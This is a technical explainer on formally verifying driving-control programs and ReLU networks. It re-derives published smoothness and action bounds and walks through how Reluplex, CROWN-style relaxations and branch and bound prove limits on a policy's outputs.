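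The search also favours short programs. It allows up to five nested if-statements, but when two programs have lap times within a second of each other, it picks the one with fewer. A program with no if-statements had a lap time of 1:01.60 on the easier track, practically the same as the best program's. On the harder track, it was about six seconds slower than the best.

The proofs cover only the program, because the program controls the car. They hold however poorly the program copies its teacher network.

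### How the programs drove

| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 s | 1:01.56 |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Standard deviation of steering, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of steering, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The program is slower on both tracks, by 13% on CG-Speedway-1 and by 45% on Aalborg, the more difficult track, but its steering varies much less. The standard deviation is a rough measure of smoothness because it depends on how widely the steering values spread over a race, not on their order. A driver who swings slowly from side to side can have the same standard deviation as one who jerks the wheel at every step.

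The program was also much less sensitive to missing data. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors returned nothing half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 71 metres on Aalborg. The program drove 1,976 and 1,477 metres.

The difference was even larger on tracks not used in training. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 completed CG track 2 and E-Road, and the program trained on Aalborg completed Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. The networks crashed on all four tracks, after 1,608 to 3,232 metres. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that programs transfer better to new situations.

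Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred because they drove more slowly. To test this, they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. On CG-Speedway-1, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap, and of those 13, 76% also finished CG track 2 and 69% finished E-Road. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 networks learned the track, but all four finished both unseen tracks. These cautious networks averaged 2:24 per lap on Aalborg, faster than the program. So a network can also transfer, given a suitable reward. They conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if the search made them faster on their training tracks.

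The 2018 results also look somewhat lucky in hindsight. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) repeated the program search with 25 random seeds per track. On Aalborg, the median lap time was 163 seconds, close to the original result, but 40% of the seeds ended in a crash. On Alpine 2, 92% did. The networks trained by DDPG had identical crash rates, as one would expect, since the search learns to drive only by copying a network.

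A cautious network may drive as well as the program, but it is still much harder to prove that the network's actions stay within a limit.

### Turning the program into formulas

Symbolic execution, which King described in 1976 as a way of testing software, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, so arithmetic operations produce formulas. At an if-statement, the run splits in two, and each branch records the condition under which the program would take it. At the end, every path through the program has a path condition and a formula for the output.

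For the acceleration program, let p be the latest track position and r₁ to r₅ the engine-speed readings. The first path takes the "then" branch. Its constants add up to 3.97 × 0.44 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.44 = 1.7688. The latest reading r₅ appears in all three terms, with a total coefficient of −3.97 − 0.01 − 48.79 = −52.77. The reading before it has 48.79 − 0.01 = 48.78, and each of the three oldest has −0.01. The result is

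**Centre path**, if −0.001 < p < 0.001: a = 1.7688 − 0.01 (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) + 48.78 r₄ − 52.77 r₅.

The "else" branch differs only in its target, so only the constant changes:

The **outer path** applies if p ≤ −0.001 or p ≥ 0.001, and it sets a = 1.608 − 0.01 (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) + 48.78 r₄ − 52.77 r₅.

A real tool may report three paths, because many programming languages evaluate the two halves of an "and" one after the other, and either half can be false. Two of the three paths then have the same formula, so the tool takes slightly longer but reaches the same result.

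These formulas are equivalent to the program, except for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. To check an upper limit U on the acceleration a, the verifier runs one query per path, combining the path condition with a > U.

For a change bound, each of the two copies can take either path. That gives four cases: the car stays inside the strip, stays outside it, enters it, or leaves it. In each case, removing the absolute values turns the query into a list of linear inequalities.

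### The change bound by hand

The published change bound for acceleration has δ = 0.006 and Δ = 0.49. Let dᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ, so d₅ is the latest difference. The earlier action a uses r₁ to r₅, and the later action a′ uses r₂ to r₆.

Suppose first that both steps take the same path. The constants cancel, and subtracting one formula from the other leaves

a′ − a = −52.77 d₅ + 48.78 d₄ − 0.01 (d₃ + d₂ + d₁).

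The proportional and integral terms multiply the latest difference by 3.97 + 0.01, and the derivative term adds 48.79 to that coefficient. One step later, the derivative term subtracts the previous difference, which produces the coefficient of 48.78 with the opposite sign.

As in the earlier two-reading example, the worst case puts the whole allowance into the latest difference, here d₅. So in the two cases without a switch,

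|a′ − a| < 52.77 × 0.006 = 0.317.

Now suppose that the car enters or leaves the strip between the two steps, which the premise allows. The two constants differ by 1.7688 − 1.608 = 0.161, which is the same as 4.02 × 0.04, the steady response to a shift of 0.04 in the target. In the worst case, the switch and the change in engine speed push in the same direction:

|a′ − a| < 0.317 + 0.161 = 0.478, or 0.477 without the intermediate rounding.

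This is below 0.49, so the published change bound holds for the revised program.

The limit of 0.477 cannot be lowered much, because ordinary-looking readings can produce a change close to it. If the engine speed is 0.300 for five readings and then 0.295, while the track position goes from 0.002 to 0, the pedal goes from 0.40 to 0.83 in 20 milliseconds, a change of 0.42. Both values are valid pedal positions, so the property permits a change that a passenger would hardly call smooth.

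The premise is also narrow. If an engine speed of 1 stood for 10,000 revolutions per minute, the allowance of 0.006 would be a change of 60 revolutions per minute over a tenth of a second. An engine that gains 2,000 revolutions per minute in a second changes by more than three times that amount in the same time, so the proof does not cover it. With a general allowance δ, the bound is 52.77 δ + 0.161. It reaches 1, the whole range of the pedal, at a δ of about 0.016, so it is useless for larger allowances. The proof therefore guarantees only that the pedal does not jump by more than about half its range while the engine is running at a nearly constant speed.

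In their 2019 paper, Verma and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to prove a similar property of a similar program in 0.49 seconds. That program has targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and coefficients of 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. Its premise allows a total of 0.003, and the published limit on the change in acceleration is 0.63. The same derivation gives 56.96 × 0.003 + 3.69 × 0.06 = 0.392, so the published limit is correct but much looser than necessary. When a solver only checks whether a limit chosen by the user holds, its result doesn't show whether a smaller limit would also hold.

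### The action bounds and the simulator's clipping

To bound the actions, Verma and colleagues assume that every engine-speed reading is between 0 and 1 and every track position is between −1 and 1. They report that, under these assumptions, the acceleration stays strictly between −54.53 and 53.03 and the steering strictly between −101.08 and 101.08.

Because each path has a linear formula, its largest value occurs when every reading with a positive coefficient is as high as possible and every reading with a negative coefficient is as low as possible. For the acceleration, the highest value comes from the centre path with r₄ = 1 and all other readings at 0:

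1.7688 + 48.78 = 50.55.

The lowest comes from the outer path with r₄ = 0 and all other readings at 1:

1.608 − 0.03 − 52.77 = −51.19.

The exact range, −51.19 to 50.55, lies inside the published one.

The steering program that belongs to this acceleration program is a single PID controller, with a target of 0 for the track position:

steering = 0.97 (0 − r₅) + 0.05 (r₁ + … + r₅) + 49.98 (r₄ − r₅).

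Collecting the coefficients gives 0.05 (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) + 50.03 r₄ − 50.90 r₅. If the first four readings are 1 and the last is −1, the result is exactly 0.15 + 50.03 + 50.90 = 101.08. The published inequality is strict, so it fails, but only at this corner and the opposite one, where every sign is reversed. It should read "at most 101.08". The error doesn't matter in practice, but a solver given the strict version would correctly return a counterexample.

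These bounds are far too wide for a gas pedal and a steering wheel. TORCS clips every command to its valid range, so the car never receives an acceleration of 50. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are not very useful there, and present them as a demonstration for systems that do not clip. The exact range shows that the program can output an acceleration command fifty times the maximum, which would be a problem in such a system.

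The extreme values occur only if a reading jumps across its whole range in one step, which no car's readings do. But clipping also matters in normal driving. If the car has been on the centre line and its track position then moves to 0.02, about ten centimetres on a ten-metre track, the steering program outputs −1.02, which is clipped to full lock to the right.

The change bound remains useful after clipping. Clipping two numbers to the same limits never moves them further apart, so if the raw acceleration changes by less than 0.477, the clipped acceleration does too. That is a meaningful restriction on a scale from 0 to 1, so the change bound is the more informative of the two results in TORCS.

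### Re-checking the published numbers

The published change bound for steering, with δ = 0.006 and Δ = 0.11, fails this kind of check for the programs as printed. The conference version gives the same two numbers and attributes the property to a policy in the appendix, which contains two steering programs, one for each training track.

If five readings of 0 are followed by one of 0.005, the total movement is 0.005, so the premise holds. The Aalborg program, given above, steers 0 at the earlier step and −50.90 × 0.005, or about −0.25, at the later one. The program for CG-Speedway-1 has coefficients of 2.76, 0.69 and 46.51, and the same readings change its steering by about 0.24. Both changes are more than twice the claimed limit, and both are small enough that clipping does not reduce them. For the Aalborg program, the correct limit is 50.90 × 0.006 = 0.305. A limit of 0.11 would require the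 premise to restrict total movement to about 0.002.

The acceleration program has a history as well. The conference version prints it with different numbers:

centre path: a = 1.96 + 4.92 (0.44 − r₅) + 0.89 (r₁ + … + r₅) + 49.79 (r₄ − r₅)

outer path: a = 1.78 + 4.92 (0.40 − r₅) + 0.89 (r₁ + … + r₅) + 49.79 (r₄ − r₅)

The published limits are the same as in the revision, but this program does not meet all of them. Entering or leaving the strip by itself changes the acceleration by 0.18 + 4.92 × 0.04 = 0.377, and the engine speed can add 53.82 × 0.006 = 0.323, for a total of 0.70. For example, if the engine speed is 0.500 for five readings and then 0.495, and the track position goes from 0.002 to 0, the output rises by 0.65. The program also exceeds the upper action bound of 53.03, because four readings of 1 followed by a 0 give an output of 57.47.

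If the sum has a minus sign in front of it, the action bounds become −54.52 and 53.02, both within 0.01 of the published limits. But the change bound would be 0.71, which still does not match.

| Program | Property | Published limit | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, revised | change | 0.49 | 0.477 |
| Acceleration, revised | range | −54.53 to 53.03 | −51.19 to 50.55 |
| Acceleration, conference version | change | 0.49 | 0.70 |
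| Acceleration, conference version | range | −54.53 to 53.03 | −50.07 to 57.47 |
| Steering, Aalborg | change | 0.11 | 0.305 |
| Steering, Aalborg | range | below 101.08 in size | up to 101.08 |
| Acceleration, 2019 paper | change | 0.63 | 0.392 |

The smoothness formula itself also needs care. In the revision, it reads: for every k,

if |RPMₖ₊₁ − RPMₖ| + … + |RPMₖ₊₆ − RPMₖ₊₅| < 0.006, then |Accelₖ₊₁ − Accelₖ| < 0.49.

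If the index counts forward in time, the premise restricts the readings from step k onwards. But the actions at steps k and k + 1 depend on the five differences between consecutive readings from step k − 4 to step k + 1, and the premise covers only the latest. It leaves out the difference between steps k − 1 and k, which has the coefficient 48.78. If the engine speed is 0 up to step k − 1 and 0.5 from step k onwards, every difference in the premise is zero, but the program's output changes by 48.78 × 0.5 = 24.4.

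The explanation in words does not have this problem. It refers to the last two actions and to the differences among the last six engine-speed readings, which are the five differences in the derivation above. The formula in the conference version also avoids the problem, because its sum runs from k − 5 to k. The revised formula also works if the index counts backwards from the present. In the 2019 paper, the sum again runs from k to k + 5, and the explanation in words is the same.

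An engineer who copied the revised formula into a solver, with time running forward, would therefore get a counterexample for a program that does satisfy the intended property. That false alarm is harmless, but in the steering example, someone who trusted the printed limit would expect the wheel to move less than half as far as it can.

### Why the proof is so easy

The derivation relies on the program having only two paths, so a change bound has four cases. It also relies on the output being linear on each path, so the worst input is at a corner of the region and can be found with simple arithmetic. A longer history adds terms to the sum but no new cases. A program with a chain of five if-statements still has only six paths and 36 cases, which an SMT solver can check one by one.

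A ReLU network is also linear on each of its pieces, but it can have a huge number of them because each neuron acts as its own if-statement. The network that taught these programs to drive has three layers of 600 neurons each, plus some smaller layers. If those 1,800 neurons are ReLUs, they have 2¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 542 digits. Many of these combinations can never occur, but a verifier has to establish which, and proving a change bound involves two copies of the network. Verma and colleagues did not try to verify the network, noting that the published tests of Reluplex had stopped at networks 300 neurons wide.

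## How Reluplex checks a network and why width defeats it

The 300 in that remark is the total number of ReLUs in each network, not its width. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver on networks with 300 ReLUs spread across six hidden layers (layers between input and output). Later work on the same networks, including *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), gives their width as 50 neurons per layer. Verma and colleagues therefore understated the gap. Their driving network, with three layers of 600 neurons, was 12 times as wide as the Reluplex test networks, not twice, and had at least six times as many neurons.

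Even 300 ReLUs was a large step forward in 2017, because earlier purpose-built tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Pairs of variables and the simplex method

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a list of linear equations. The simplex method is a standard way to decide whether such a list has a solution that keeps every variable between a lower and an upper limit. It arranges the equations in a table, each with one variable on the left expressed in terms of others on the right. The variables on the right can move freely within their limits, and they determine the values of those on the left. When a left-hand variable is outside its limits, the method swaps it with a right-hand variable in the same equation that has room to move in a helpful direction, then sets the variable that was outside its limits to an allowed value. This swap is called a pivot. If no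 right-hand variable in that equation has such room, the equations have no solution within the limits.

A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Reluplex represents each one by two variables: z for the weighted sum that goes in and h for the value that comes out. Linear equations tie z to the previous layer and h to the next. The solver keeps the condition h = max(0, z) on a separate list and lets a pair violate it for a while. The procedure is:

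1. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all equations and limits, ignoring the ReLU conditions.
2. If every pair happens to satisfy h = max(0, z), return "satisfiable" along with these values.
3. Otherwise, pick a violated pair and repair it by changing z to match h, or h to match z. The repair can push other variables outside their limits, so go back to step 1.
4. If the same pair keeps needing repair, split the problem into two linear cases. In one, the neuron is on (z ≥ 0 and h = z). In the other, it is off (z ≤ 0 and h = 0). Solve each case separately.
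5. If every case fails, return "unsatisfiable".

As it searches, the solver uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable. If the lower limit of z rises above zero, the neuron is on in every remaining solution, and if the upper limit falls below zero, it is off in all of them. In both cases, the solver doesn't need to split the pair.

Reluplex differs from general-purpose solvers by splitting late. A solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or condition may have to work through all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues split a pair only after five repairs, a number they found by experiment.

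### A policy with two neurons

The following policy is small enough to check by hand:

a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the action a stays below 0.6. The engineer queries the opposite, whether a can reach 0.6. Two neurons have four on/off patterns.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
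| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x, so at most 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| off | on | none, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5 | – |

Three patterns are feasible, and none of them reaches 0.6, so the bound holds.

Reluplex reaches the same verdict without listing the patterns first. Leaving out some bookkeeping variables, its equations are

x = z₁, z₂ = z₁ − 0.5, a = h₁ − h₂,

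with the limits −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0.6. The right-hand variables start at zero, which makes a = 0. That is too low, so a pivot turns the last equation into h₁ = a + h₂, and the solver sets a to 0.6. The repairs then begin:

| Step | x and z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | Violated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first simplex solution | 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 | first |
| raise z₁ to match h₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | second |
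| raise h₂ to match z₂ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | first |
| raise z₁ to match h₁ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | second |
| raise h₂ to match z₂ | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | first |

Repairing either pair breaks the other, and x increases by 0.1 per round. The fifth repair of the first pair brings x to 1, the upper end of its range, but the second pair is still wrong.

The solver now splits on the first neuron. If it is off, h₁ is 0 and a = −h₂, which cannot be positive, so two of the four patterns are eliminated. If it is on, a = x − h₂, and the solver splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is off, a equals x, which is at most 0.5, and if it is on, a is exactly 0.5. None of the three cases satisfies the query, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

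Tightening the limits takes only a few additions and makes even these splits unnecessary. Since h₁ = a + h₂, where a is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at least 0, h₁ is at least 0.6 and the first neuron must be on. Then x is at least 0.6, so z₂ is at least 0.1 and the second neuron must be on too. But with both on, a is 0.5, which contradicts a ≥ 0.6.

### The collision-avoidance experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The original design was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. An experimental version replaced it with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and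 two speeds, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The paper reports ten properties, including these six:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the 41 |
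| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

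Property 1 has the same form as a conditional action bound, and successful proofs took 2.7 hours on average. Property 3 took 11 minutes per network, but it covers a tiny input region, with distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and similarly narrow ranges for the other inputs. Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and the solver did not finish. An action bound for every sensor history is more like property 7.

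Another experiment shows the effect of the region's size more directly. Katz and colleagues took a fixed input point and checked whether the advisory stays the same when each of its values changes by up to δ. For one of their five test points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1, so a tenfold increase in δ made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

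General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simple queries that all had solutions, Reluplex answered each in 93 seconds or less, while the general-purpose solver Z3 failed to solve any within four hours per query. Z3 did later prove the change bound of a driving program in half a second.

The counterexample for property 8 confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples for property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

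The Reluplex paper also describes the two-copy encoding that a change bound needs, and uses it to compare a network's outputs on any two nearby inputs. This comparison worked only on small networks. Marabou has since replaced Reluplex.

### Possible patterns and patterns that occur

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible on/off patterns, and the driving network has about 10⁵⁴². A change-bound query uses two copies of the network, which squares these numbers to about 10¹⁸¹ and 10¹⁰⁸⁴.

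Only a minute fraction of these patterns can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat cut through the space of inputs. The cut is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. A pattern occurs only if it belongs to one of the pieces between the cuts. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number of pieces for m cuts in general position and n inputs:

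C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of m. The two-neuron policy has two cuts, at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and one input. The formula gives 1 + 2 = 3, the number of feasible patterns found above. For one layer of 50 neurons with five inputs, it gives about 2.4 million, compared with 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

In later layers, the cuts bend wherever an earlier neuron switches. They can then cross each other more often, and the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin and Rolnick show that networks with random weights rarely come close to this maximum. As a rule of thumb, these networks average at most Nⁿ/n! pieces for N neurons and n inputs, whatever the depth. Training changed the count little in their experiments on image data. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the rule gives 2 × 10¹⁰, 80 orders of magnitude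 below 2³⁰⁰.

A restricted input region contains even fewer linear pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) describes an exact analysis of the region for property 2, which confines three of the five ACAS Xu inputs to narrow bands. The analysis produced 114,155 output sets for one network and 679,523 for another, roughly one per linear piece. It did not finish within 48 hours on some of the networks.

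Sensor histories increase the count because the number of inputs is the exponent n in Nⁿ/n!. Two sensors with five readings each give ten inputs, which raises the estimate for 300 neurons from 2 × 10¹⁰ to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A change-bound query for the same policy has 12 inputs and 600 neurons, which gives about 5 × 10²⁴. The last figure is only a rough guide because the theorem behind the rule excludes networks that reuse weights.

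### How width weakens the limits

The solver rules out patterns that cannot occur mainly by tightening limits. On ACAS Xu, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits often settled all the others. The 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of about 37,000 splits each, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network.

To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, the solver multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its variable and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds the results. This assumes that every variable can take its worst value at the same time. In the two-neuron policy, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, so the computed upper limit of a is 1. The true maximum is 0.5, because h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 0.5.

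In a wider layer, each sum has more terms and so more room for this kind of error. Suppose a layer has w neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, and the weights leading out of it have a typical size of √(2/w), a common choice at the start of training. The computed range of each sum in the next layer is then about w × √(2/w) = √(2w) wide, which is 10 for a layer of 50 and 35 for a layer of 600. The sum's typical variation does not grow this way, because the weights shrink as their number rises and many terms cancel. So at a width of 600, much more of the computed range consists of values that never occur than at a width of 50. If a neuron's computed range includes zero, the neuron is unstable, meaning the limits cannot fix it as on or off, even if its true sum never changes sign. The next layer's calculation starts from these inflated ranges, so the excess multiplies.

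Each split also accomplishes less in a wide layer. Every sum in the next layer has one term per neuron, so fixing a neuron settles one of 50 terms in a layer of 50 but only one of 600 in a layer of 600. The solver therefore usually needs many more splits before a range excludes zero. Even if splitting 10% of the neurons were again enough, a network with 1,800 neurons would need 180 nested splits instead of 30. The number of cases could then reach 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, instead of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

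The Reluplex team's *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports from initial experiments that many layers with few neurons each are generally easier for the solver than few layers with many neurons, but it gives no figures. The worst-case theory suggests the opposite. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of linear pieces of the order of w to the power L × n, for L hidden layers of width w and n inputs. With five inputs, six layers of 50 could have up to about 10⁵¹ pieces, but a single layer of 300 only about 10¹². The two findings are compatible if trained networks stay near Hanin and Rolnick's average, where depth hardly affects the count. The solver's speed then depends more on how quickly its limits rule out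 patterns, and narrow layers help with that.

Width also makes each simplex step take more computation. A pivot rewrites one equation and substitutes the result into all the others, so it can change every entry in the table. An ACAS Xu network has one equation for each of its 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, and each equation can involve up to 610 other variables, for a total of about 186,000 entries. A network with three layers of 600 neurons has about 1,800 equations in 3,600 variables, or 6.5 million entries, and adding a second copy of the network quadruples that. Many entries are zero at first, because each sum involves only the previous layer, but pivots gradually fill them in. Katz and colleagues write that a large network can require millions of pivots.

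### NP-completeness and the worst case

Some of this difficulty comes from the verification problem itself, not from Reluplex. The problem is to determine whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also provide one for every other problem in NP.

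Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, "not q" becomes 1 − q, and a clause with the parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause's output is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and computing it takes a single ReLU. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the clause outputs add up to the number of clauses, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

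But a network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also force each input to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original method also allows values in between, such as 0.5. They replaced it with the condition |x − ½| = ½, which two ReLUs can express and only 0 and 1 satisfy. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a solution by running the network on the input, but had not shown that the input can always be written briefly enough for this to take polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which leaves only linear conditions that can be solved in polynomial time. Reducing the depth does not avoid NP-completeness, since the result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

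NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles. A particular trained policy may be much easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Proving an action bound means showing that no violating input exists, and nobody knows a way to give every true bound a short proof.

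NP-completeness alone also does not imply that verification takes exponential time. It rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Researchers obtained sharper lower bounds by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Under this hypothesis, Froese and colleagues proved that going through a network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

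OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT, and its versions with longer clauses, in a time of about

2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

which eventually grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c above zero. The lower bound of Froese and colleagues has therefore lost its support. It may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis and is unaffected.

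The refutation does not provide a faster verifier either. The algorithm works on logical clauses, and Fortnow points out that translating other NP problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Translating a network's weighted sums would probably have the same effect, because representing the digits of each sum takes many true/false variables. The gain also appears only at large sizes. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent does not fall below n until n exceeds 65,536. Fortnow predicted a week later on the same blog, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method behind practical SAT solvers.

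## How later verifiers compute bounds, and which to choose

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and it proves the property by completing the search without finding one. Most verifiers in use in 2026 instead compute a guaranteed bound on the action and split the problem into cases only if that bound is too loose. They try methods that need little computation before those that need more, and an engineer working step by step would follow the same order.

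The two-neuron policy, a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x from −1 to 1, is small enough to try each method by hand. Its largest action is 0.5, and the task is to prove that a is at most 0.6.

### Searching for a counterexample

Trying to prove a false property wastes time, so a verifier normally looks for a counterexample first, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from many random inputs, moves each in the direction that brings the action closer to a violation, and moves any input that leaves the region back to the edge.

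From x = 0.2, the search climbs to x = 0.5, where the action levels off at 0.5. From x = −0.5, it never moves because the policy is flat there, so the method needs many starting points. No starting point leads to an action of 0.6.

When a counterexample exists, this search is often enough to find one. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on four sets of image-classification queries. The initial search found all 307 counterexamples that the verifier found, in a few seconds or less on average. But the search can miss some counterexamples. SoundnessBench, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, contains networks with counterexamples deliberately placed where PGD has trouble finding them.

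### Interval bounds

The proof method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. As calculated earlier for the two-neuron policy, the first neuron is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the action is at most 1 − 0 = 1.0. This limit is too loose to prove 0.6 because the intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

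### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, keeps that record by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, with computed limits l and u. A neuron that these limits fix as on or off is already linear. For an unstable neuron, where l < 0 < u, Li and colleagues give these lines:

α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

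The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because every such line stays on or below the graph.

To get an upper limit on the action, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. Write the action as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
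3. Each line contains a z, which is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer. Substitute those sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the policy's inputs remain. Then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result largest.

A lower limit works the same way with the lines exchanged. Terms from the same input can cancel in step 3, which never happens with intervals.

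The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs limits for every neuron before it can bound the action. It can find each neuron's limits by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that ends at that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the routine calculation in training a network.

In the two-neuron policy, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The second neuron enters with a minus sign, so it gets its lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together:

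a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

The result depends on the slope:

| α | Upper limit as a formula | Largest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5x + 1 | 1.5 |

A common rule sets α to 0 when the neuron's range extends further below zero than above it, as it does here, and to 1 otherwise. With that rule, the linear relaxation gives a bound of 1.0, which is no better than the interval bound.

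### Optimised relaxation

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can search for the α that gives the lowest limit. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with a method called α-CROWN, which adjusts α by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. In a large network, each unstable neuron has its own α. The verifier can stop adjusting these values at any time and still have a valid limit.

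For the two-neuron policy, the best slope is α = 0.5, which cancels x and gives a limit of 0.75. This is still too loose to prove a limit of 0.6. At x = 0.5, the lines allow the first neuron to output 0.75 while the second outputs 0, so no method that uses these lines and treats the neurons separately can rule out an action of 0.75. The remaining error comes from the width of the region.

### Branch and bound

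Cutting the region into pieces narrows the neurons' ranges and brings the lines closer to the ReLUs. Cut the range of x at 0:

- **x from −1 to 0.** The first neuron's sum is at most 0 and the second's is at most −0.5, so both are off and a = 0.
- **x from 0 to 1.** The first neuron is on and outputs x. The second neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is still unstable, and a ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x.

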